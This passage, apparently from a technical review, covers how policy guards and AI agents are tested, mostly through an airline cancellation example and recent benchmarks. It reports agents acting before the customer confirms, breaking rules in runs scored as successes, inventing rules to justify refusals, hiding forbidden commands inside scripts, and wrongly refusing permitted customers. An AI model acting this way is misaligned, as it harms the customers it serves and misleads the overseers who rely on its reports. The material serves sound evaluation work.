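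This is a reasonable precaution for a mining algorithm, but the score then measures how closely a policy keeps to the evidence in the log, whereas an allow test for an American secretary checks whether the policy is right. The mined policy would fail that test, and the company could then decide whether to add a rule or wait until someone complains. Scenario tests are possible here only because someone can be asked whether a request should be allowed. With thousands of users and permissions, nobody can decide every unlogged request, so it makes sense to choose among mined policies by universal cross-validation and to write scenarios for the permissions that matter most.

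### Learning from an agent's behaviour

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to AI agents. It records an agent during a trial period in which people give it only legitimate tasks. For each tool, it then learns three kinds of restriction: the tools the agent may use before that tool, the text patterns the inputs must match, and the allowed ranges for values such as processing time and time of day. Anything outside these limits counts as a violation.

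They tried it on a research assistant and an IT support agent. Each application had 60 legitimate tasks for learning, 40 more for testing, and 10 test tasks with wrong or malicious inputs.

| Application | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 0 of 10 | 5 of 40 |
| IT support | 2 of 10 | 3 of 40 |

In another six legitimate tasks, the language model behind the agent made a mistake, such as inventing a file name, and the learned policy stopped it. Abaev and colleagues don't count these as wrongly forbidden, which seems right because the actions weren't legitimate even though the requests were. A test label therefore has to describe the action the agent proposes, not just the request it received.

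Four of the eight wrongly forbidden tasks had unusually long inputs or took unusually long to process. The other four used tools in sequences that the agent hadn't used during the trial period. Both kinds of error are typical of policies learned from a log, because the system forbids behavior that the log doesn't contain.

The printed example of a learned policy suggests tests that would be more informative than another batch of random tasks. The policy lets the research assistant read files only between 07:33:09 and 20:25:33, apparently because the earliest and latest recorded uses fell at those times. Nobody decided to forbid researchers from working at nine in the evening. An allow test at that hour would fail, and somebody would then have to choose a real limit or remove this one.

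The example also permits access that it should forbid. According to the paper, its pattern for file names limits the agent to text files in two folders, "Cars" and "AI". As printed, the pattern has three alternatives, one for each folder and a third that accepts any path without a space. The agent could therefore read a file called "salaries.txt" in a folder called "HR". A forbid test with such a file would have exposed the error.

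The malicious inputs the paper shows for the research assistant are further from the boundary than that. They include an email address with two @ signs, one with no @ sign, and a path to the Windows program folder. A simple format check would reject the faulty addresses. A harder test would send a confidential summary to a correctly formatted address that belongs to a stranger.

Patterns learned from only 10 training tasks were so general that they accepted almost any input, while those learned from 60 were much stricter. A policy learned from too little data can pass every allow test because it restricts almost nothing. Ten forbid tests per application are enough to detect this, but they only roughly estimate how often the finished policy wrongly allows an action.

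### Small tests for trained classifiers

Unlike a mined policy, a trained classifier, such as a neural network that labels messages as acceptable or unacceptable, has no list of rules that a person can read, so researchers in language technology turned to small targeted tests. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published the best-known method, CheckList, in 2020. The tester lists the abilities that a model needs, such as understanding negation, and writes up to three types of test for each. Testers can use all three types on policies too.

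| Type of test | What the tester does | Airline example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Tries a simple case with a known answer | The customer has not confirmed, so the verdict is forbid |
| Invariance | Changes something irrelevant and expects the same answer | The customer has a different name |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change whose effect can go only one way | The airline cancels the flight, which may turn forbid into allow but never the reverse |

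The last two types are useful when nobody has decided the correct verdict. A tester may not know whether a customer can cancel at exactly 24 hours, but does know that the answer must not depend on her name and that a second ground for cancelling must not make her position worse. Templates with blanks for names, verbs or objects can generate hundreds of test sentences from each idea.

Ribeiro and colleagues found that commercial systems for judging whether a text is positive or negative often failed on simple negations, despite good results on standard test sets. In an experiment with language-technology practitioners, those who used CheckList, their testing method, wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many faults.

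HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, applies the idea to hate speech detection. Its 3,728 short messages cover 29 functions, 18 for hateful messages and 11 for harmless ones that resemble them. For example, one group of harmless messages quotes hateful remarks to condemn them. The tested classifiers were too sensitive to particular words, so they flagged many messages that objected to abuse. A held-out sample of social media posts may contain too few such messages for these errors to affect the score.

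Multilingual HateCheck extended the hate-speech tests to ten more languages in 2022. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023), the collection of look-alike questions described earlier, applied the method to chatbots. In 2024, OR-Bench provided 80,000 harmless prompts that a model might mistake for harmful ones. These collections test models against general ideas of harm, but a company's guard has to apply that company's rules.

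Two recent benchmarks for such guards are PolicyGuardBench, which has the conflicting labels mentioned earlier, and VIOLA, which contains records of several agents working together. *AgentPolicyForge* reports that only 4,640 of the 12,000 items in PolicyGuardBench both contain enough information for a verdict and have a label that matches that verdict. One guard missed 9.9 per cent of the violations in the full set but only 0.3 per cent in this subset. The subset favours the guard somewhat, because it leaves out the items whose labels look wrong. Even so, missing a violation isn't the guard's error when the item lacks the fact needed to detect it.

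### Building tests for a guard

Researchers at Amazon Web Services published *AgentPolicyForge* in October 2026. Its main aim is to produce labelled cases for training and testing guards. The policies in the resulting dataset, PolicyGym, come from templates in ten families, including limits on amounts, prohibited hours, protected records and access to one's own records only. For example, the template "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" becomes "Each transfer must not exceed $500" in an environment with a tool for transferring money. Each template comes with a small program that checks the rule.

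Each case starts with a *seed*, which states the intended action and its important values. A violating seed breaks one chosen rule, while a compliant seed satisfies every rule that applies. Of the 5,655 usable seeds for the training data, 2,863 were violating and 2,792 were compliant. The researchers used separate seeds for the tests. The method doesn't require violating and compliant seeds to form minimal pairs, which differ in only one fact.

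A language model turns the seed into a user's request. An agent that hasn't seen the policy then proposes a tool call, and a simulated environment carries it out. The label applies to this call because the agent may not do what the seed was meant to elicit. A call can succeed and still violate the policy, as when τ-bench's booking system carries out a forbidden cancellation. The guard under test has to judge the call without seeing the result.

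Every violating case in the test sets uses a tool that the policy permits. A guard therefore has to detect that the transfer is for $600, or that the record belongs to somebody else, and can't succeed by learning a list of forbidden tools.

The labels come from the checking program, which gives a verdict where it can, and from a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, whose proposed labels a human reviewer examines. A case enters the test set only if the program reaches a definite verdict and the reviewer approves the model's label. The researchers discard rejected cases instead of relabelling them, which makes the remaining labels more trustworthy but probably also removes some of the cases that a guard would find hardest.

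The two test sets contain 1,070 and 304 episodes, selected from 1,620 and 540 candidates respectively. Half of the episodes are violations and half are compliant. The larger set uses environments that resemble those in the training data, while the smaller one uses environments from groups that do not occur there, although both sets share the same templates and simulator. In a later check, a reviewer who couldn't see the labels agreed with 98 of 100. The reviewer considered the other two episodes compliant, but the dataset labels them as violations.

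No human reviewed the training labels, and they show why a second source of labels is useful. The program and the language model gave opposite verdicts on 191 of 3,311 records. In 180 of these, the program found a violation and the model did not. A test set labelled by the model alone might have included many such cases as tests of allowed actions.

### Both error rates

An episode can contain several tool calls. *AgentPolicyForge* counts a violating episode as wrongly allowed if the guard allows any forbidden call, and a compliant episode as wrongly forbidden if the guard blocks any call in it. The table gives percentages of episodes. "Similar" and "new" refer to the two groups of environments.

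| System | Wrongly allows, similar | Wrongly allows, new | Wrongly forbids, similar | Wrongly forbids, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5 | 99.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8 | 13.2 | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a ready-made guard | 32.5 | 28.3 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Prompted GPT-6-luna | 16.6 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 19.1 |
| Prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
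| Prompted Phi-4 | 15.0 | 17.1 | 28.4 | 31.6 |
| Prompted Qwen3-14B | 19.6 | 17.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 8.2 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 5.9 |

Evaluating these systems requires both error rates. PolicyGuard-4B blocks very few compliant episodes but lets through almost a third of the violations. Phi-4 and the agent with the policy in its prompt miss about the same share of violations in similar environments, but Phi-4 blocks three times as many compliant episodes as the agent.

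Training halved the number of violations that Qwen3-14B missed but roughly doubled or tripled the number of compliant episodes it blocked. Compared with Claude Haiku 4.5 in similar environments, the trained guard wrongly allows 2.25 percentage points fewer episodes and wrongly forbids 2.25 percentage points more. Which is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The guards are harder to compare with the agent that has the policy in its prompt, because that agent can revise its plan, while the guards judge a fixed list of calls.

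The figures also depend on how the tester treats the guard's answer "verify", which asks for a further check. In the table, only "block" stops a call. If "verify" stops it too, the results for the 535 violating and 535 compliant episodes in similar environments change like this:

| Qwen3-14B | Only "block" stops a call: missed | Only "block" stops a call: wrongly blocked | "Verify" stops it too: missed | "Verify" stops it too: wrongly blocked |
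|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 105 | 19 | 17 | 78 |
| After training | 44 | 40 | 16 | 67 |

Before training, the guard already flagged nearly all the violations, but it often answered "verify" instead of "block". If a company sends every "verify" answer to an employee, training would prevent one additional violation in these tests and spare the employee 11 unnecessary checks. If the company lets those calls through, training would prevent 61 violations but block 21 more customers. The tester therefore has to know how the company handles "verify" answers before choosing the scoring rule.

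The results outside PolicyGym are less encouraging. In a small trial with 180 cases, a language model simulated the tools' responses in other kinds of software. Training reduced the number of violations the guard missed from 18 to 2 out of 90, but increased the number of compliant calls it blocked from 31 to 43 out of 90. On VIOLA, the trained guard flagged 12 of the 18 compliant records. This is partly because each record contains about 15 calls, and one false alarm is enough to flag the whole record. If a guard had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each compliant call, independently of the others, it would flag 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 per cent, of compliant records with 15 calls.

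*AgentPolicyForge* does not compare its guards with a complete set of coded checks, and says that developers can use such checks directly where they exist. For the $500 limit, a line of code tested at $500 and $500.01 is better than a guard that misses one violation in twelve. A trained guard is more useful for requirements that are hard to code, such as whether a customer really agreed to a cancellation. But PolicyGym includes only cases that a program can check, so the tests leave out most requirements of this kind. The program for "dual approval", the closest of the ten families, checks only that somebody has filled in the approval field.

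## Testing rules about sequences and systems that choose their own actions

The guards in the previous section judged tool calls they were given. An airline's service agent chooses its own calls, so the tester sets up a starting state (the booking and the rest of the database) and a customer with a request, then lets the agent run. The tester then checks the *trajectory*, the ordered record of the agent's actions and the resulting states. In τ-bench and similar benchmarks, a language model plays the customer.

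Forbid tests are even easier to pass by mistake when the system chooses its own actions. An agent that mistypes the booking number and gives up has not cancelled anything, so it passes a test that expects no cancellation. The test should also require the agent to look up the right booking and give the customer the right reason for refusing.

### Why the final state is not enough

Many benchmarks check only how the database looks at the end. Here are two runs with an ill, insured customer who wants to cancel:

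| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up the booking | The agent looks up the booking |
| 2 | The agent asks whether to cancel it | The agent cancels it |
| 3 | The customer says yes | The agent asks whether to cancel it |
| 4 | The agent cancels it | The customer says yes |

Both runs end with a cancelled booking and a "yes" in the conversation. Only run 1 follows the policy. In run 2 the agent was lucky, because the customer could have said no at step 4. A checker that compares the final database with the expected one passes both runs, and so does one that searches the conversation for a confirmation without checking when it came.

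Estimates of how many successful runs contain a violation vary widely. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on τ-bench and found violations in 27 to 78 per cent of the runs the benchmark counted as successes. They check what the agent did separately from what it said, so an agent that correctly refuses a cancellation but invents a rule to justify it also fails. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three models, although the researchers examined 131 cases by hand. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports violations in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench. Some of the violations it counts are minor. In 128 of 140 runs, for example, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the benchmark's instructions forbid.

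*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) gives a much lower figure. In one set of airline runs, only 10 of 189 successes broke any of the rules the researchers had coded. According to the paper, the number is low because a forbidden change to the database usually makes the final state wrong too, so the run fails. But the paper also cites runs by Yu and colleagues in which 17 of 98 successes contained a violation. On AgentDojo, another benchmark for agents that use tools, the number was 71 of 570.

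These studies test different rules, so their percentages aren't comparable. Checking the final state is a fairly good way to detect forbidden changes, but it can't test a rule about order when the right and wrong orders lead to the same result.

### Rules about order

Whether an action breaks a rule about order depends on what has already happened. So in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) define a policy as a function of the agent's identity, the path so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation. In one of their examples, an agent reads a database and then sends an external email. Either step may be harmless alone, but together they could leak confidential data. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

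The airline's confirmation fact C has to become a statement about the path:

C at step t = the customer agreed to cancel this booking at some step before t, and has not withdrawn since

The tester can then write short trajectories in which the booking always qualifies for cancellation and only the conversation differs.

| What happens before and after the agent cancels | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent asks, the customer agrees, the agent cancels | allow |
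| The agent cancels, then asks, and the customer agrees | forbid |
| The agent asks, the customer wants to think about it, the agent cancels | forbid |
| The customer agrees, then changes her mind, and the agent cancels | forbid |
| The customer agrees to cancel one booking, and the agent cancels another | forbid |
| The customer agrees, asks about her baggage, and the agent cancels | allow |

The last row is an allowed case that resembles a forbidden one. A checker that looks for the "yes" only in the message just before the cancellation would wrongly forbid it.

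Many rules about order need a condition like "has not withdrawn since". *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction files that 64 software projects provide for AI coding agents. Of the 1,361 rules in these files, 16 per cent depend on more than one event, and 81 per cent of the projects have at least one such rule. A typical one is to run the tests before committing (saving a version of the code). It means that the tests must have succeeded after the most recent edit, but an agent could satisfy the literal wording by running the tests in the morning, rewriting the program and committing it in the evening. A suite for this rule needs a trajectory with an edit between the tests and the commit, and another in which the tests run after the last edit but fail.

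When the checker is a language model, its instructions affect which way it errs. *HINTBench* (2026) has a judge look for skipped checks, irreversible actions without the user's confirmation, steps in the wrong order and missing authorisation. These are also good violations to write tests for. The judge must lean towards "unsafe" when in doubt, which will produce more false alarms. For the long records in VIOLA, *AgentPolicyForge* adds a second step that discards findings based on optional instructions or on rules that don't apply to the situation.

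### Five trajectories for each rule

ActPlane is a system that enforces such rules inside a computer's operating system. To test it, Zheng and colleagues picked 38 rules from 15 projects, 18 of them about more than one event. For each rule, a coding agent wrote two compliant trajectories and three violating ones without seeing how any of the tested systems express their rules. For a rule against uploading changes directly to a project's main version, the five could look like this:

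| Kind | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted action near the boundary | The agent uploads to a separate draft version | allow |
| Look-alike | The agent prints the forbidden command in a help text | allow |
| Direct violation | The agent runs the forbidden command | forbid |
| Violation through a script | The agent writes a script containing the command and runs it | forbid |
| Hidden violation | The agent runs a harmless-looking build command that triggers the upload | forbid |

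The last two kinds are worth copying for other agents. If the airline's tool for changing a reservation cancels the old booking in the background, a guard that monitors only the cancellation tool will miss that cancellation.

The 38 rules gave 114 violating and 76 compliant trajectories. After each replay, the tested agent could continue for up to five steps, and a language model judged the outcome.

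| System | Violations not corrected | Compliant trajectories wrongly stopped | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that filters tool calls | 70 (61%) | 28 (37%) | 48.4% |
| Text patterns | 76 (67%) | 28 (37%) | 45.3% |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 73 (64%) | 24 (32%) | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 87 (76%) | 1 (1%) | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 28 (25%) | 18 (24%) | 75.8% |

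If the agents then complied, a system that stopped everything would score 60 per cent, more than any of these except the full ActPlane.

The first error column counts violations that ActPlane missed and those it detected but the agent didn't correct. ActPlane detected about the same number with and without explanations (88 and 86 of 114). Agents complied after 86 of the 88 detections when they received an explanation, such as an instruction to run the tests first, but after only 27 of the 86 when they received a bare refusal. The second column probably depends on the agents' reactions too. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of ActPlane's 18 wrongful stops to rules that were too broad, yet the version without explanations, which has the same engine, had only one wrongful stop. A tester who wants to know whether the rules are right should record each rule's verdict before the agent reacts.

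Zheng and colleagues also let a language model revise the rules once after seeing the 28 failures, and the revised rules gave the correct result for 26 of them. But the team reran only those 28 trajectories, so nobody knows whether the revised rules block compliant actions more often than the original rules did.

### Duties

An agent can break some rules by failing to act. For example, the airline's agent violates the policy if it apologises to a customer with a partly flown trip and ends the conversation instead of transferring her. A guard that checks proposed calls can't detect this, because there is no call to check.

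A test for a prohibition fails at the first forbidden action. A test for a duty needs a deadline, such as the end of the conversation, because until then the agent may still do what the policy requires. If a run stops early because it reached a step limit, the test has no result.

Tests of a duty also need cases where the required action would be wrong, because otherwise an agent that transfers every customer would pass. Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, included both kinds of case in a benchmark of agents that vet bank customers. In one scenario, the agent must find out who really owns a company, check that person and report the case to a superior. In its counterpart, a customer has the same name as a politically exposed person (someone whose public office calls for extra checks) but a different date of birth and nationality, so reporting the case would be a mistake. A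 program turns five basic scenarios into 100 variants by changing details such as amounts and countries. Some changes reverse the correct action, as when a holding company's stake falls from 26 to 24 per cent.

### Four kinds of check

Li and Wang's benchmark has ten rules and needs no language model to judge them. A program applies four kinds of check, which would also suit the airline:

| Check | Airline example |
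|---|---|
| Required before | The customer's confirmation must come before the cancellation |
| Allow list | The agent may use only the tools for looking up, cancelling and transferring |
| State assertion | The booking must belong to the customer in the conversation |
| Forbidden when | The agent may not cancel when part of the trip has been flown |

A duty fits the first kind if the tester treats closing the conversation as an action. For example, if a trip is partly flown, the agent must make the transfer before closing the conversation.

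The program starts with a fresh copy of the database, repeats the recorded calls one by one, and evaluates the rules in the state at each call. Suppose the airline has a rule against cancelling a booking that is already cancelled. A check on the final state would report a violation after every correct cancellation, because the booking would by then be cancelled. The clock causes a similar problem, since a booking that was 23 hours old when the agent cancelled it may be 25 hours old when the checker runs. Replaying works only if the record contains everything the rules depend on, including the time and any changes made by somebody other than the agent. Li and Wang also have the environment keep the record, so that an agent can't pass by falsely claiming to have done something.

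Every task comes with a scripted run that the checker must accept and at least one that it must reject. These scripts test the checker before any agent runs. In one script that the checker must reject, the agent asks the customer with the politician's name for her date of birth but not her nationality, and then wrongly reports her. For the airline's confirmation rule, runs 1 and 2 above could serve as these scripts.

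### Facts that get lost on the way

Li and Wang used these checks to compare three ways of organising agents. In the simplest, one agent does everything. In the second, three agents work in sequence, and each sees only a summary from the one before. In the third, a coordinator gives assignments to specialised agents and sees only their reports. The table shows how often the summaries omitted a relevant fact that an agent had discovered, in tasks where the fact had to pass through two summaries.

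| Model | One agent | Sequence | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0 of 27 | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

Facts missing from summaries led to both missed checks and false suspicion. Nobody checked the company's owner when the coordinator's summaries left out who owned it, and the customer became a suspect when they left out the different date of birth and nationality. At the airline, a first agent could learn that a customer is ill and insured but write only that she wants to cancel, and a second agent would then refuse her. The second agent would have followed the policy on the facts it had, so it helps to check the summaries as well as the decision to find where the error occurred.

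The figures support only part of this comparison. A single agent writes no summaries, so its zeros are true by definition, and the other percentages come from 16 to 30 cases each. The difference between the two models suggests that stronger ones lose much less, and both are now old. Overall, only 8 of 596 runs completed the task, avoided serious violations and reported the case exactly when they should have. In each arrangement, between 37 and 54 of about 100 runs ended early.

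### Cases that the database can support

A test of an agent needs a database in which the scenario is possible. If a customer asks to cancel a booking that doesn't exist, a refusal doesn't show whether the agent follows the cancellation rules. EDGEGEN, a system by Abichandani and colleagues, generates requests and finds matching database entries for them.

A language model first extracts the five most important rules from the policy. EDGEGEN then forms all 2⁵ = 32 subsets of these rules, including the empty one. Each subset contains the rules that the agent would break by doing what the customer asks, while the expected response follows all of them. The language model removes impossible combinations, and a program that can query the database looks for a real customer and booking that fit. A final step checks that the names and numbers exist and that the agent's tools allow the expected response.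 The customer may lie, and an agent fails if it believes her, for example when she claims that the airline cancelled her flight but the database shows that it didn't.

In one generated airline case, a customer wants to cancel her return flight and get compensation. Her economy booking is uninsured and more than 24 hours old, and the airline hasn't cancelled the flight. The agent has to refuse both requests and explain why.

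Another generated case is labeled as a test of whether the agent states the booking reference and lists the baggage allowance. But its two pass conditions cover only the choice of airports and the search for a connecting flight, so an agent that ignores both rules can pass. The automatic scoring is also unreliable. When people examined runs that it had marked as successful, only 6 of 10 in the airline domain and 4 of 10 in a second benchmark were correct. The rest involved wrong pass conditions, missing task details or mistakes by the model acting as judge. Twenty runs are too few for a precise error rate but enough to justify reading a sample of passes before trusting the score.

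The main results of the paper concern training. Abichandani and colleagues trained six models on successful runs of the generated cases and tested them on three sets of 10 to 15 human-written tasks. The average score rose for all 18 combinations of model and task set. The largest relative gain on the airline tasks was from 0.26 to 0.37, for the small model Qwen2.5-3b. The number of rules in each training case made a big difference to this model:

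| Trained on cases that challenge | Best score per task, on average |
|---|---|
| (no training) | 0.35 |
| no rule | 0.39 |
| one rule | 0.67 |
| two rules | 0.24 |
| three rules | 0.38 |

The same training made almost no difference for a slightly larger model, which was already at 0.89. Better training doesn't show that the cases would expose a faulty agent. Measuring that would require running the cases on agents with known faults, as in mutation testing.

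### Starting states for reinforcement learning

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may steer a spacecraft or a character in a game. It receives no request, so the scenario is just the starting state. A 2023 survey by Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, found that the form of a test case varied from paper to paper. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition. A test case x consists of a starting state and a key that fixes all the random events in the simulation. Running a policy π from x produces a trajectory, and the oracle is a function that returns 0 if the trajectory is acceptable and 1 if it is not:

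O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π))

Here exec runs the policy and TC is the failure criterion. For a spacecraft that should land safely, the starting state could be a high altitude with little fuel, and TC would return 1 if the spacecraft crashes or runs out of fuel. With the key fixed, a policy that makes no random choices of its own produces the same trajectory every time.

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for running such tests. Most simulators have a "reset" function, which starts a new run, and a "step" function, which carries out one action. Gimitest wraps both, so the tester's code can set the starting state and check the situation before and after each action. This is similar to Li and Wang's replay, but the checks happen during the run.

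Gross and colleagues tried it on a publicly available policy for landing a spacecraft on the Moon. They varied only the initial sideways and vertical forces on the craft. Three ways of choosing the forces found failures in different places. Random choices showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the craft was pushed down and to the right, while the two methods that build on earlier results found separate clusters of failures. A tester who uses only one method will probably miss some weak spots.

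Gimitest can also run tests without a known correct outcome. In a game where the policy has to balance a pole on a cart, Gross and colleagues made starting states easier by bringing the pole closer to upright. If the policy succeeds from the harder state and fails from the easier one, something is wrong with it. They found more than 100 pairs of states where this happened. The directional tests in CheckList rely on the same idea.

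### Choosing tests by running many policies

For the airline, the policy text tells the tester whether an agent has a permitted way out. In a game, some starting states are hopeless. If a spacecraft is one metre above the ground at full speed, the crash says nothing about the policy. Betten and colleagues deal with this by running many trained policies from each state and keeping only those from which at least one policy survives. Each case gets a difficulty score:

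difficulty = 0 if every policy fails, otherwise the share of policies that fail

With 15 policies, the highest possible score is 14/15. Choosing cases only by difficulty could produce hundreds that are nearly identical, so the method groups cases by how differently the policies behave and how confident they are, then keeps the hardest case in each group.

Betten and colleagues tried this on simple versions of four Atari games, where a policy failed if the game ended within ten steps. They used 15 policies to select the cases and tested 20 others. For comparison, they built suites from the failures of a single policy. In Seaquest, a submarine game, 49.8 per cent of the test runs failed with the single-policy suite and 60.7 per cent with the new method. In the other three games, the difference was about 5, 17 and 6 percentage points. In Space Invaders, only 38 per cent of the single policy's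 failures came from states that at least one other policy survived, so most of that suite may have been impossible to pass. Using more policies to select the cases made the suites harder, but each additional policy helped less and took just as much computing time.

This selection procedure discards any state from which all the policies fail, so it can miss a weakness they share. They may share one because they all came from the same training method. When every airline agent fails a test, testers can have a person check the test against the policy text instead of discarding it automatically. The expected verdict may be wrong, as it was for many τ-bench tasks, or the agents may all have the same fault.

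### When a few questions are enough

All these tests sample an agent's behaviour, so they can always miss a fault in an untested case. In *Value Alignment Verification* (2020), Brown, Schneider and colleagues asked when a short test, which they compare to a driving test, can prove that an agent will behave correctly everywhere in its environment.

They assume that the agent has a reward function and always acts to get as much reward as possible. They also assume that the reward for a state s is a weighted sum of features that the tester knows:

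R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The features φ describe the state, and the weights w express how much the agent likes or dislikes each feature. The agent is aligned with the tester if everything optimal under its own weights is also optimal under the tester's.

In their example, a robot crosses a small island represented by a grid. The tester assigns 50 points to the goal, −1 to each square of land and −50 to each square of water. Each question shows the robot two routes and asks which it prefers. If it prefers route A to route B, its weights must satisfy

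w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

where Φ adds up the features along a route, counting later squares slightly less. Each correct answer rules out some of the weights that the robot could have. The tester works out which constraints guarantee good behaviour and removes those that follow from the others. For the island, two questions remain. The robot has to prefer reaching the goal to walking over more land, and walking over land to entering the water. If it answers both correctly, it will take a best route from any square on the grid.

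The ">" sign matters for a robot that gives every square zero points. Such a robot might take the right route during a test by chance, but it fails the questions because it has no preference between the two routes.

The proof no longer works if the tester can observe only actions. A policy may choose partly at random, so a correct action in one state doesn't rule out a wrong action the next time the agent is in that state. Brown and colleagues then use rules of thumb to choose which states to test. The best one was almost always right in random grid worlds, but with any of them, an agent that should fail can pass.

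The test also becomes less reliable when people can't write down their own reward function. In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues inferred it from choices between pairs of routes. One six-question test based on a simulated person's choices classified every agent correctly. In a first trial, a test based on real people's choices was right 72 per cent of the time.

An airline agent built on a language model is unlikely to satisfy the assumptions. Its decisions may depend on things that aren't on the tester's list, such as the customer's tone. It may also say it prefers to ask before cancelling but then cancel without asking, in which case its answers are a poor guide to its behaviour.

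Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially built environments can be enough to verify an agent, within a chosen margin of error, for infinitely many other environments with the same states and reward function. But the tester has to know what the agent would do in every state of both environments. For an airline agent, that would mean knowing its response to every possible conversation.

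## Scoring the results and keeping the tests up to date

Few policy models satisfy the assumptions behind a proof like the one by Brown and colleagues, so testing usually ends with a list of passes and failures. How much the tester can learn from the list depends on how they count the failures and where the cases came from.

### Both error rates, clause by clause

Suppose an airline agent takes 200 tests with these results:

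| Clause | Wrongly forbidden | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Flight cancelled by the airline | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Insurance | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Confirmation | no tests | 1 of 20 |

The agent passes 94 per cent of the tests, yet it refuses nine out of ten customers whose only ground is insurance. These failures barely affect the total because the suite has 120 tests of the 24-hour rule and only 20 of the insurance rule. It helps to report the two kinds of error separately, since the agent wrongly forbids 11 per cent of allowed actions and wrongly allows 2 per cent of forbidden ones, but only the breakdown by clause shows where the problem is.

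*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, reports separate results for tasks where the agent should go ahead, divert or stop. GLM-5.3-Flash made the right decisions in all three attempts on 31 per cent of the "go" tasks, but on none of the 18 "divert" tasks. Eleven of the 13 agents scored zero on the "divert" tasks by this measure.

Untested clauses belong in the table too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting, for each type of requirement, the share of required checks that ran, because otherwise many easy checks can hide one that never ran.

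The tester should also report how serious the errors are. The two wrongly allowed cases in the table count the same, but an agent that cancels a few minutes after the deadline has done less harm than one that cancels a booking the customer wanted to keep. Ideally, the policy's owner grades the clauses by severity before the tests run, so the results can't influence the grades.

### When forbidden requests are rare

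A test suite may contain as many forbidden cases as allowed ones, but in real use most requests are usually legitimate. Take a policy that wrongly forbids 5 per cent of permitted requests and wrongly allows 8 per cent of forbidden ones. On 100 allow tests and 100 forbid tests, it blocks 97 requests, and 92 of these blocks are right. Now suppose it handles 10,000 real requests, of which 1 per cent are forbidden:

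| | Policy allows | Policy blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted requests | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Forbidden requests | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The error rates are the same, but 495 of the 587 blocks are now wrong, or 84 per cent. In general, if p is the share of requests that are forbidden, f the share of permitted requests that the policy blocks, and m the share of forbidden requests that it lets through:

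share of blocks that are wrong = (1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + p(1 − m))

If 20 per cent of the requests were forbidden, perhaps because people were attacking the system, only 18 per cent of the blocks would be wrong. The tester therefore needs an estimate of p to predict what the policy's users will experience. If p were 1 per cent, most blocks would be right only if f fell below 0.93 per cent.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. This policy is right on 95 per cent of the 10,000 requests, while one that allows everything is right on 99 per cent. Which policy is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The 495 wrong blocks do more total damage than the eight violations unless a violation is at least 62 times as bad as a wrong block.

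### What a clean pass supports

If a policy is wrong on a share q of all cases, its chance of passing n randomly chosen cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for q gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean pass, called the 95 per cent upper bound:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Random cases, all passed | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
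| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 cases raises the bound from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent. Some software instead reports a standard error, which is zero when every run passes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a standard error of zero doesn't show the true success rate is 100 per cent.

The bound must be calculated separately for each of the two kinds of error. If 1 per cent of requests are forbidden, a random sample of 300 contains about three of them. If the policy handles all three correctly, this shows only that it wrongly allows at most 63 per cent of forbidden requests. Getting 60 forbidden requests would take a random sample of about 6,000.

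The bound also doesn't apply to designed cases, because the tester chose them for what they reveal rather than at random from the requests the policy will receive. For the five MC/DC cases of the airline policy, the formula gives an upper bound of 45 per cent. That is far too high for a short piece of code whose author made at most one small mistake, but it could be too low for a language model that handles those five cases correctly and fails whenever a customer writes in Spanish.

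Rewording a scenario tests whether the wording matters, but it doesn't add a new situation. Suppose a tester writes ten scenarios, rewords each one 30 times and gets 300 passes. If the agent treats all versions of a scenario alike, this is evidence from only ten cases. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent, even if the ten scenarios were a random sample.

### Systems that answer differently each time

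An agent built on a language model can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so the tester has to run each test repeatedly. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only the average success rate, and too often they calculate it from a single run.

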